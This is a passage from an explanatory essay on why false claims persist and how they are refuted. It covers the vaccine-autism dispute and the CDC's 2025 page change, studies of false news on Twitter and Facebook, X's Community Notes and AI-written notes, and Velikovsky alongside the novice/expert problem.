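A claimant can replace "mercury" with "aluminium" in a second, and the refuter then needs a new study. A new ingredient does raise a new question, and scientists also revise theories that fail, but these revisions don't seem to have made believers any less confident. Every version rests on the same two observations, that parents notice autism after vaccination and that diagnoses rose while the vaccine schedule grew. Chance explains the timing, and doctors' broader definition of autism and greater readiness to diagnose it explain much of the rise. Refuters still have no single cause of autism to offer instead, which leaves a gap in the explanation like the one that readers of the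 warehouse fire story filled with paint and gas.

### "Not ruled out"

On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced its page on vaccines and autism, as *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* describes. On the old page, which Good Morning America quotes, the agency had written that studies showed "no link" between the two. On the new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, it rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have not "ruled out" a link with the vaccines that babies receive. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-time anti-vaccine activist, directed the change. More than 60 organisations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, answered that researchers had studied the claim for over 25 years and all reached the same conclusion, ABC 17 News reported.

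The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page with an asterisk. In an April 2026 copy, the CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. By September the agency had replaced that footnote with one about the unknown causes of autism.

No study can rule out an effect completely, as the 2019 Danish study shows. About 1% of the children in it had an autism diagnosis. If 100 of 10,000 unvaccinated children have autism, the study's ratio of 0.93 predicts 93 cases among 10,000 similar children who had the MMR vaccine. The confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from 85 to 102 cases. The data are therefore compatible with the vaccine causing two cases per 10,000 children or preventing fifteen, so a person who says that studies have not ruled out harm could just as truthfully say that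 they have not ruled out a benefit.

A larger study would narrow the interval, but slowly, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of children. Narrowing it from about 8.5 percentage points on either side to one would take about 72 times as many children, or 47 million, which is about eight times the population of Denmark. The interval would still have some width, and a determined claimant could point to its upper end.

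The study does rule out a large effect. At the top of the interval, the vaccine would account for two cases in 102, far too few to explain the rise in diagnoses. The interval accounts only for chance, not for other sources of error, such as differences between families who vaccinate and families who don't. The CDC also objects that such studies overlook vulnerable children. Hviid's team looked separately at children with autistic siblings and found no increase, but no study of this size would detect a vulnerability that affected one child in 100,000.

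The CDC has a better point about the vaccines given in the first year. It accepts that official reviews found strong evidence that the MMR vaccine is not associated with autism. In 2012, though, the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. That justifies more research, but it doesn't support the CDC's insinuation that a link is likely. The Danish aluminium study has since tested the main remaining suspected cause in those vaccines.

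The CDC handles that study less fairly. It concedes that the researchers found no increased risk, then picks out one result from the supplementary material: a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. The study tested 50 conditions at a 95% threshold, so chance alone should produce two or three "significant" results, and dividing the children by year of birth produces more. The main result was also significant, but in the other direction, with a 7% lower risk of neurodevelopmental disorders per milligram. Nobody concludes from it that aluminium prevents these disorders. More likely, families whose children got every dose differed in other ways, and a bias of that size could also hide a small harm. ContagionLive's *Danish study finds no increased risk from aluminum containing childhood vaccines* quotes Hviid as saying that "very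 small effects, especially for rare conditions, cannot be completely excluded". Careful scientists have to acknowledge this uncertainty, which gives claimants a statement to quote.

The CDC's wording changes the burden of proof. If doctors may call vaccines safe only after ruling out every possible effect, no number of studies will be enough.

### A war of attrition

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which the side that stays longer wins and every round uses up both sides' resources. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to describe animals that compete by waiting instead of fighting. In a simple version, each side has a fixed amount of time.

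Suppose a claimant needs one hour to repeat a claim, a refuter needs 20 hours to answer it, and both have 200 hours to spare. The refuter can answer ten times. The claimant can continue for 200 rounds, and the last 190 go unanswered. The refuter stays longer only if

refuter's budget ÷ claimant's budget > cost ratio,

which here means having more than 4,000 hours. A refuter who works this out in advance may decide not to start.

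The refuter can last longer by reusing an answer. Suppose the first answer takes 20 hours and each later one takes half an hour, enough to send a link and a short note. The refuter's 200 hours now last for 361 rounds, and the claimant runs out first. Reuse worked well in the American court that handles vaccine injury claims, where more than 5,000 families blamed vaccines for their children's autism. The court heard six test cases on the MMR and mercury theories and rejected all six in 2009 and 2010, so it didn't have to try thousands of cases in full.

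The claimant's best response is to change the claim. If a new version takes five hours to develop and each version needs a new 20-hour answer, then in 200 hours the claimant can produce 40 versions while the refuter answers ten. Even a sincere claimant gains this advantage by moving on to the next suspected cause.

The model leaves out reputation. Wakefield lost his career in Britain, which would have stopped many people, but he also gained admirers who saw him as a martyr. The model also assumes a single claimant with limited time, but new people keep taking up the claim.

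Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* describes how this feels to the person answering. People join an interminable argument because they feel they have to, whereas they join a productive discussion because they want to. Newcomers keep such arguments going because they haven't heard the answers and aren't bored yet. A newcomer may innocently ask a question that the other person has already debated two thousand times. Millions of people become parents every year, and many of them will ask a doctor about vaccines and autism for the first time. A tired doctor may wrongly treat them as claimants who refuse to stop.

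The essay suggests pointing newcomers to earlier discussions and no longer expecting everyone to defend their beliefs on demand. One commenter replied that this can turn into a demand to read a 100-page document before raising an objection. The advice is also risky for a paediatrician, because a parent who gets only a link may go home without having their child vaccinated.

### Federal support for the claimants

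Budgets also change. Health agencies used to pay for much of the refuting, but under Kennedy federal money has gone into looking for a link between vaccines and autism. Seitz and Tahir (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* that millions of dollars had gone to a Nebraska nonprofit that was cooperating with his plan to search medical records. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August 2026, more than a year into the research, Kennedy had missed his own deadline and produced no evidence that vaccines cause autism.

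Policy moved ahead without the evidence. *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11 in January 2026, and that a federal judge blocked the change in March because the agency had bypassed its advisory committee. On 10 August, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for similar cuts. The order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), presents the aim as matching other developed countries and does not mention autism, though Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. But its proposals closely match old versions of the claim. It recommends splitting the MMR vaccine into three injections, as Wakefield recommended in 1998, and giving vaccines at separate visits as far as possible. It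 also calls for alternatives to aluminium.

The American Academy of Pediatrics called the order dangerous and said that no new evidence justified it, and the American Medical Association also objected (Patient Care Online's *New Childhood Vaccine Executive Order Draws Criticism From AAP, AMA, NFID* (2026)). The order has little legal force because federal vaccine recommendations go through a separate process. KFF expects no immediate or sweeping effect, partly because states increasingly set their own policies (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026)). Kennedy has not given up. In September he spoke to the anti-vaccine group he once chaired and praised Wakefield for "courageously" raising questions, according to *RFK Jr.'s Secretive Autism Crusade Endangers People With Autism* (2026), an attack on his research programme by the advocacy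 group Defend Public Health.

### Vaccination rates and belief

In England, about 92% of two-year-olds had received the MMR vaccine in the mid-1990s. The share fell to 80% in 2003–04, recovered to about 93% ten years later and has since slipped to about 89%. The drop to 80% was fastest in 2001–02, when newspapers were covering the scare heavily, so the claim probably caused much of it. The recovery began around the time of Deer's first report. The report may have helped, as may fading press interest and campaigns to vaccinate children who had missed doses.

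MMR coverage among American children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. The decline began during the COVID-19 pandemic, well before Kennedy took office or the CDC changed its page, so neither started it. Missed appointments and anger over COVID-19 vaccines are at least as plausible causes as fear of autism. Measles cases in the United States reached a 35-year high in 2026. Lower coverage helps to explain the rise, but outbreaks also depend on how tightly unvaccinated children cluster.

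In a 2024 Gallup poll, 13% of American adults said that vaccines cause autism, up from 6% in 2015, while 36% said they do not and 51% were unsure. In April 2025, KFF asked people to choose between true and false, and about a quarter said it was definitely or probably true that the MMR vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Most people therefore reject the claim if they have to choose, but only about a third do if they can say they don't know. The CDC states that roughly half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a role. These parents are a much smaller group and have a painful reason to look for a cause, so their answers tell us little about parents in general.

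More than nine in ten American children still get the vaccine, which is the best reason to think refutation isn't futile. Since only about a third of adults firmly reject the claim, many parents must be vaccinating their children while unsure about it. They may trust their doctor, fear measles more, or need the vaccine for school. Refutation can work without winning over every doubter or getting Kennedy to stop, as long as paediatricians and state health officials accept the evidence and act on it. School requirements probably help a good deal to keep the vaccination rate high, and the August order advises states to reconsider them.

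## False news on Twitter and the notes meant to correct it

Researchers have had nearly three decades to answer the claim that vaccines cause autism, but a false post on social media often gets most of its attention within a day. A correction therefore has to come quickly. Much of the evidence on how such posts spread comes from Twitter, renamed X in 2023.

### Rumours from 2006 to 2017

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral compared true and false stories on Twitter from 2006, its first year, to 2017. They counted any tweeted claim as news, whether or not a journalist had reported it. A cascade is one person's tweet of a claim and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it. If ten people tweet the same story independently and nobody retweets them, the story has ten cascades of size one.

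The researchers sorted true stories from false ones using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with each other 95 to 98% of the time. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of these organisations' websites, traced each reply back to the original tweet, and collected all of that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades (a tweet and its retweets) involving about 3 million people.

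False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True cascades rarely grew beyond 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones grew to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. These figures count people who passed a story on, since the researchers couldn't see who only read it. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers, so popular accounts did not explain the difference. After allowing for such differences between accounts, the researchers found that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Removing suspected bots did not change the main results.

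However, the figures describe single cascades, and a true story was more likely than a false one to have over 1,000 cascades. If 2,000 people independently tweet a news report and each gets five retweets, 12,000 people have spread the story, but no cascade includes more than six people. Comparing cascades can therefore make false news look more dominant than it was.

### Cascades of equal size

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled through longer chains of people. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander re-examined this finding in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades usually have longer chains than small ones, whatever the story is about. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared.

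Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* explains that a false story that reaches 100 people spreads in much the same way as a true story that does, but false stories reach 100 people more often. Juul and Ugander describe false stories as more "infectious".

A modest difference in infectiousness can make a large difference in size. If each person who posts a story leads *R* others to repost it on average, and *R* is below 1, then

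average cascade size = 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*).

With an *R* of 0.5, the average cascade has two people. If people are 70% more likely to pass a story on, *R* rises to 0.85 and the average cascade grows to 6.7 people, more than three times as many.

The reanalysis implies that a platform would slow true and false news about equally by restricting accounts with huge followings or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of shares. Ugander preferred measures that make people less likely to share false stories in particular, such as asking them to consider whether a story is accurate.

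### Stories nobody checked

The Twitter study's main sample included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to check. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 false stories become popular. If fact-checkers examine all 10 and 90 of the others, 10% of the false stories in the data will be popular instead of 1%. Fact-checkers have less reason to write about a true story just because it is popular, so false stories could appear to spread more easily than they do.

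The researchers anticipated this objection and collected a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. A program picked out likely rumours from tweets posted in 2016, and three students checked them. False rumours again spread further and faster, which is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not cause the difference. But the program was designed to detect rumours, so both samples leave out most ordinary true news, such as an undisputed election result.

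*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison and got a different answer. It covered posts that American adults shared between July 2020 and February 2021. Among the 12 million posts with at least 100 reshares, fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 false and only about 2,000 true. Posts rated false grew more slowly than other posts and averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all posts in this group.

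Facebook was trying to limit false posts at the time and took emergency measures around the presidential election, so the study cannot show how those posts would have spread without its intervention. The study is also compatible with the Twitter study, because false rumours can spread more than true rumours without spreading more than news in general.

### Why people pass false claims on

Vosoughi and colleagues thought novelty was part of the explanation. They compared the rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with a sample of the tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true rumours did, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. It is easier to surprise people if you can make things up. But the researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty causes people to retweet, and surprising stories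 may also appeal to people for other reasons.

Another view is that people care about accuracy but often don't think about it while scrolling. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (2021), Stewart, Arechar and colleagues tested which headlines people would click on or share. They recruited 511 members of the public and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. Both groups strongly preferred headlines they thought were accurate. Yet among headlines from 20 misinformation sites, those that seemed less accurate got more engagement on Facebook, while among headlines from 20 mainstream sites they got less.

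Stewart and colleagues explained this with a mathematical model in which a site mixes true and false stories. The site publishes more false stories when engagement is high and uses true ones to win readers back when they drift away. As a result, inattentive readers engage more with the false stories even though they prefer the truth. But the survey evidence is weaker than it looks, because being asked about headlines may prompt people to think about accuracy when scrolling would not.

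Partisans may share a false claim because it hurts the other side. In the Twitter data, false political stories spread further than any other kind of false story, but politics also interests many people who aren't trying to help a party. *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024) models the incentives of news outlets. In the model, a false story attracts attention to an outlet but later damages its credibility. Strongly partisan outlets publish more falsehoods than centrist ones, and when one side publishes more, the other tends to follow. The model assumes that falsehoods attract attention, so it isn't evidence that they do.

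People may also want justifications for what they already believe or have decided to do. Someone who wants to leave the EU may welcome a claim that makes leaving look sensible, and may not examine it closely. This could explain why Leave and Remain supporters disagreed so much about whether the £350 million slogan was true. But they would also disagree if they simply trusted their own side's campaigners more.

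These explanations mostly concern ordinary users, who may account for little of the spread. González-Bailón and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of Facebook users generated most of the content there that fact-checkers had rated false. If a small group does most of the sharing, its motives could differ considerably from those of the average person in a survey.

### How a Community Note gets onto a post

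X's main method of correcting false posts is Community Notes, which began as a small pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and opened to the wider public in November 2022. Any user can ask for a note on a post that seems misleading. A volunteer then writes a note of at most 280 characters, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays the note under the post only if enough raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

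To work out who normally disagrees, X's software uses people's past ratings to place each rater on a scale of viewpoints. In simplified form, it then looks for the numbers that best fit

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Suppose raters give a note 1 if they find it helpful and 0 if they don't, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Suppose also that the baseline and leniency add up to 0.4. If both camps rate a note 1, its helpfulness is 0.6 and its slant is 0. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, its helpfulness is 0.1 and its slant is 0.5. The second note's helpfulness would still be 0.1 if its supporters made up 90% of the raters, so a large majority from one camp can't get a note approved.

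*Rescuing Counterspeech* defends this kind of rule. A correction that pleases only people inclined to believe the claim probably doesn't correct it, and a correction that pleases only people who already disbelieve the claim probably won't persuade anyone else. But under such a rule, an accurate note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, according to a paper by X's Community Notes team, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those displayed later disappeared when their status changed. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that 88% of all notes were still waiting for more ratings in October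 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years.

Some of these notes should stay hidden, and volunteers often write more than one for the same post. The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on that subject entirely accurate.

### The timing problem

Posts spread less once a note appears on them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts that never got a visible note but had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that, a post with a note got 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected.

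Over the posts' whole lives, however, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%. The two sets of figures are connected by

overall reduction = share still to come when the note appears × reduction after the note.

About three-quarters of the reposts came before the note, with about 25% (11.6 ÷ 46.1) still to come. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a more recent estimate of 18.1 hours for the median delay between a post and its note, and an average of 6.25 hours for a post to get half of its reposts.

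Suppose a false post would get a million views without a note, and half of its remaining views and reposts arrive every six hours. Suppose also that a note has the effect Slaughter and colleagues measured, no matter when it appears. The results are then as follows.

| Note appears after | Views already gained | Views prevented | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 109,000 | 120,000 | 41% |
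| 6 hours | 500,000 | 67,500 | 23% |
| 18 hours | 875,000 | 17,000 | 6% |

A note that takes 18 hours to appear prevents fewer than 2% of a post's views, while one that takes six hours prevents four times as many. People who saw the post before the note appeared may never see the note. *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Musk, X's owner, said in July 2026 that the platform would send users direct messages about posts that receive notes. These messages could help with the 875,000 views that a note comes too late to affect.

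Even when a note appears promptly, many people still share the misleading post. In an early experiment by Twitter, notes reduced likes and reposts of misleading posts by 25 to 34%, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters still happened. Some people may have overlooked the note or thought it was wrong. Still, if people shared false posts only because they weren't paying attention to accuracy, one would expect a correction directly under the post to have a larger effect.

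### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed outsiders to run AI programs that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. A year later, the number of notes approved for display each day had risen by 86%. In February 2026, X added "collaborative notes", which its chatbot Grok drafts and revises using volunteers' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

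Raters have tended to prefer AI notes to human ones. In the first seven months, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. Some of the gap could be because AI and human writers choose different posts, but Arora and colleagues cite a field test in which AI notes also got better ratings than human notes on the same posts. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one.

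Speed has improved less. The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A program can write a note quickly, but only after users have signaled that a post looks doubtful, and people still have to rate the note. In the largest list of candidate posts that X offers to AI writers, the typical post is already about three hours old. By that age, a post that gets half of its reposts in 6.25 hours will have had roughly 29% of all its reposts.

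X itself runs the most productive AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 displayed. It discards most of its drafts and withdraws notes that the first raters dislike, which spares the volunteers some work. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. AI has made refutations much easier to write, so raters' time is now the scarce resource.

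Users who don't want to wait for a note can ask Grok about a post. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok replied in a median of 59 seconds, while 84.4% of the posts never got a note of any kind. Only 968 had a visible note when the researchers collected the data, and 55 of those had one before the first question to Grok. Many of the posts may not have needed correcting, since posts Grok judged true received about half of all the likes. Grok's answers appear without a vote by people who disagree with one another, so they are faster than notes but less checked.

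### Who writes the notes in late 2026

By September 2026, six accounts run by X were writing 55% of the notes that appeared. DiResta objects that Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and that X has reclaimed much of that power. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and is subject to the same limits. But outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to X's data, while X's engineers get both free.

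Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Miller and colleagues work on the program they are defending, and DiResta has built a competing AI writer, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Volunteers can still reject anything that X's accounts propose, but whoever writes most of the notes strongly influences which posts get corrected and how the corrections read.

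Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar schemes, and a note written for one platform might also be useful on another. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X during one week in May 2026. They found 140 of them, in 916 posts. For 438 of those posts, a suitable note already existed on X when the post went up, so a reused note could have appeared immediately. Their automatic matching system is not yet reliable enough to run unsupervised, because more than a quarter of the matches it made in a test were wrong.

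## Velikovsky's catastrophes: a reader who cannot judge the argument

A volunteer who writes a Community Note can usually link to a source that ordinary readers understand. Immanuel Velikovsky's critics had a harder job. Velikovsky, a Russian-born psychoanalyst, published two long, heavily footnoted books in the early 1950s that rewrote ancient history and a good deal of astronomy. Readers without training in either field could follow his argument but couldn't tell whether it was any good.

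In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had thrown out Venus as a comet, which passed close to Earth around 1500 BC. He thought this had caused the plagues of Egypt in Exodus and disasters described in myths from other parts of the world. In *Ages in Chaos* (1952), he argued that historians had dated much of Egyptian history five or six centuries too early. His later dates let him match events in Egyptian records with events in the Bible.

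Astronomers objected that no known process could throw a planet out of Jupiter and then settle it into the nearly circular orbit Venus has now. Venus also consists mainly of rock and metal, while Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium. Historians pointed to letters found in Egypt between pharaohs and kings of Assyria and Babylon. Those kings are dated from separate records, so if the pharaohs are moved by five centuries, they no longer lived at the same time as the kings they wrote to. Radiocarbon dates from Egyptian plant remains, published in 2010, agree with the conventional chronology to within a few decades.

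### Convinced by both sides

The blogger Scott Alexander read *Ages in Chaos* when he was young. In his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he first posted in 2013, he recalls finding the book so persuasive that he hardly saw the point of looking for rebuttals. When he did read them, they persuaded him just as completely, and he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and changed his mind again, and this went on for several more rounds.

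Alexander escaped by reading other fringe authors. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have an overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Since he didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, he decided to believe the professors and ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded. He called this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up when nothing seems to work.

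His reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In ancient history, false theories convince me about as often as true ones do.
2. If so, the fact that a theory convinces me is almost no evidence that it is true.
3. So when a theory about ancient history convinces me, I should keep roughly the opinion I had before.

The second premise follows from probability theory. The first is a claim about one reader and one subject, and Alexander's evidence for it is suggestive but incomplete. If five incompatible theories all convinced him, at least four were false, so false theories can convince him. But he was reading some of the best writers in the genre. If he had also dismissed a hundred duller books after a few pages, false theories would convince him much less often than this experience suggests.

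To see how much the first premise matters, suppose that 1% of unorthodox theories about ancient history are true, and that a reader finds 90% of the true ones convincing and 80% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 theories, 100 are true and 90 of those convince the reader. Of the 9,900 false ones, 7,920 do. So

probability that a convincing theory is true = 90 ÷ (90 + 7,920) ≈ 1.1%.

Being convinced has raised the reader's estimate of the probability that the theory is true from 1% to 1.1%. For a specialist who finds the same share of true theories convincing, but only 5% of false ones, the estimate would rise from 1% to about 15%.

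Alexander says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument might be right. That goes further than this calculation allows, because the reader should still give the theory about a one in ninety chance.

The same calculation applies to refutations. This reader finds a sound rebuttal of Velikovsky convincing, but would find a bad one convincing almost as often, so a convincing rebuttal should hardly change the reader's mind. A refuter can therefore do all the work and gain very little. The claimant only has to produce another plausible reply to return the reader to their original view.

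### The novice and two experts

Alexander solved his problem by choosing whom to believe instead of what to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) examined how a novice who has no time to become an expert might decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Jurors are in this position when expert witnesses contradict each other, and so are the judges in AI debates. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and saw difficulties with all of them.

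The first is how the experts argue. A novice who can't tell whether a rebuttal is correct may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves many unanswered. Goldman took this as a fallible sign of greater knowledge, but he warned that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice. Duane Gish would often have passed this test while his opponents failed it. The test would not have helped Alexander, because both sides always had an answer.

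A novice can also ask how many other experts agree. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true theories and 20% of false ones. If a theory starts with even odds, that expert's support raises its probability to 80%. A second expert who is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently raises it to 94%. However, if the second one simply repeats whatever the first says, the probability stays at 80%, and a thousand more followers would not change it. In Goldman's analysis, a second opinion adds support only if

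P(second agrees | theory true, first believes it) > P(second agrees | theory false, first believes it).

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not always hold. It may fail when a follower copies everything a teacher says but chose the teacher carefully, because that choice is some evidence that the teacher is reliable.

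Astronomers and historians had separate reasons for rejecting Velikovsky, which makes their agreement more convincing. But each group knew only half of the subject. The astronomer Carl Sagan recalled a professor of Semitic languages who dismissed Velikovsky's history as nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy, whereas Sagan had more or less the opposite reaction.

Credentials are easier to look up, but they also depend on expert agreement, because universities give degrees to people who have mastered what their staff consider the basic facts and methods. If the staff are wrong, their graduates probably are too. In long disputes, both sides can usually find someone with excellent credentials.

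A novice can also look for bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, but a gap this wide is a reason for caution. Bias is harder to detect when an entire profession shares it. Velikovsky's supporters suspected astronomers of this kind of bias. Astronomers gave them more reason for suspicion in 1950 by threatening to boycott the textbooks of his publisher, Macmillan, which then transferred his bestseller to a rival.

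Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for the people they train.

Velikovsky predicted that Venus would be hot when many astronomers expected milder conditions, and his admirers still cite this. The surface is about 460°C. But he attributed the heat to the planet's recent and violent birth, whereas astronomers attribute it to a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere that traps the sun's warmth. He also expected the clouds to contain hydrocarbons, but they consist mostly of sulphuric acid. A novice who has heard only about the temperature will give him far too much credit.

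In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues that difficulties like these defeat the whole list, because applying any of the tests properly takes expertise that novices lack. For example, scientists constantly rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether they rely on it too much. Track records are also hard to judge, even in everyday life. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the car needed them. Levy thinks people use these tests to extend the trust they already have, so those who start out trusting the wrong experts will go on to trust more of them.

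Levy is probably right about disputes such as the one over climate change, where organised groups work hard to look like genuine experts. Velikovsky's case is easier for a novice to judge. To side with him, a novice would have to believe that astronomers, historians and later the radiocarbon laboratories were all wrong, each for different reasons. That is possible, but even a novice who can't read Assyrian can see that it is unlikely.

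### Why a false theory can sound better than a true one

A novice may even find false theories more convincing than true ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI, suggests one reason in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. An inferential distance is the number of steps or concepts a listener needs before a point makes sense. Yudkowsky speculates that people evolved in small bands where everyone had the same background knowledge, so this distance was never more than a step or so. People therefore expect a good point to be obvious, and think that someone who keeps insisting on a strange one must be lying or crazy.

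In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist, who knows how often simple theories have succeeded in science, finds this a powerful argument. Someone without that background finds it mildly interesting and mistakes the biologist's confidence for arrogance, and the biologist decides that the listener is stupid. Yudkowsky offers no test of his evolutionary story, but the misunderstanding he describes does not depend on it.

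Suppose a true theory takes ten unfamiliar steps to explain, and a listener accepts each step with a probability of 90%. The listener will accept the whole theory only 35% of the time (0.9^10), but will accept a false theory with two such steps 81% of the time. If this were the usual pattern in some field, finding a theory convincing would be evidence against it, and the 1% in the earlier example would fall to about 0.4%. But not all false theories are short, and Velikovsky's was not.

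Velikovsky's theory did offer a single explanation for many puzzles. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this is part of the attraction of conspiracy theories. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some sign that they have thought about a question for long enough. Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that they often use the feeling of clarity. People who understand a subject can see how its facts fit together and easily come up with new explanations. But a false theory can produce the same feeling, and people may then stop looking before they find its faults. The inventor of a false theory even has an advantage, because they can adjust it to be satisfying without worrying about whether it fits the evidence.

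Some theories also include a reason to dismiss their critics. If a radio host warns listeners that the newspapers will call him a liar, and the newspapers then do so, his listeners may trust him more, because he predicted the accusation and they enjoy being able to explain it.

Nguyen presents the central idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. As a remedy, Nguyen suggests becoming suspicious of effortless ideas that seem to explain everything. That suspicion would have helped Velikovsky's readers. But the theory of evolution also explains an enormous number of facts with a few simple ideas, so suspicion should lead readers to check an idea further, not to reject it immediately.

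### Only believers finish the argument

Defenders of an unusual theory often say that most people who have properly studied the arguments for it end up agreeing. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that this may be so even if the theory is false, because people who are unconvinced by the first arguments rarely go on to study the rest. His examples of claims that could benefit from this were that Sikhism is true and that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money.

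If 1,000 people start reading the ten-step argument and each stops at the first step they reject, about 387 reach the tenth step and 349 accept the conclusion. So 90% of the people who read the whole argument believe it, but only 35% of those who started it do. The other 651 rejected different steps, and each step was accepted by about nine in ten of the people who considered it. Believers can therefore easily conclude that every objection is eccentric, even though most readers had one.

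The same thing would happen if the theory were true, so an outsider can learn very little from a high rate of agreement among those who finish. If doubters give up early, the people who know a fringe theory best may be its supporters. Few Egyptologists would read several rounds of replies about Velikovsky, and his supporters complained, with some justification, that critics had attacked *Worlds in Collision* before reading it. A critic who gives up early may have good reasons, but is easy to accuse of not engaging with the arguments.

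### How gullible people are

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is much more optimistic about ordinary people's judgment. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argued that people are hard to persuade because they compare a new claim with what they already believe and consider who is making it. He also argued that most propaganda and advertising changes few minds.

The best evidence for his side comes from research on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles reporting experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. Fact-checkers had identified most of the false news. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a true item will be higher than one of a false item about 79% of the time. Participants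 also made larger errors in doubting true news than in believing false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. They were more sceptical of news that favoured the other political side, but no worse at telling true from false.

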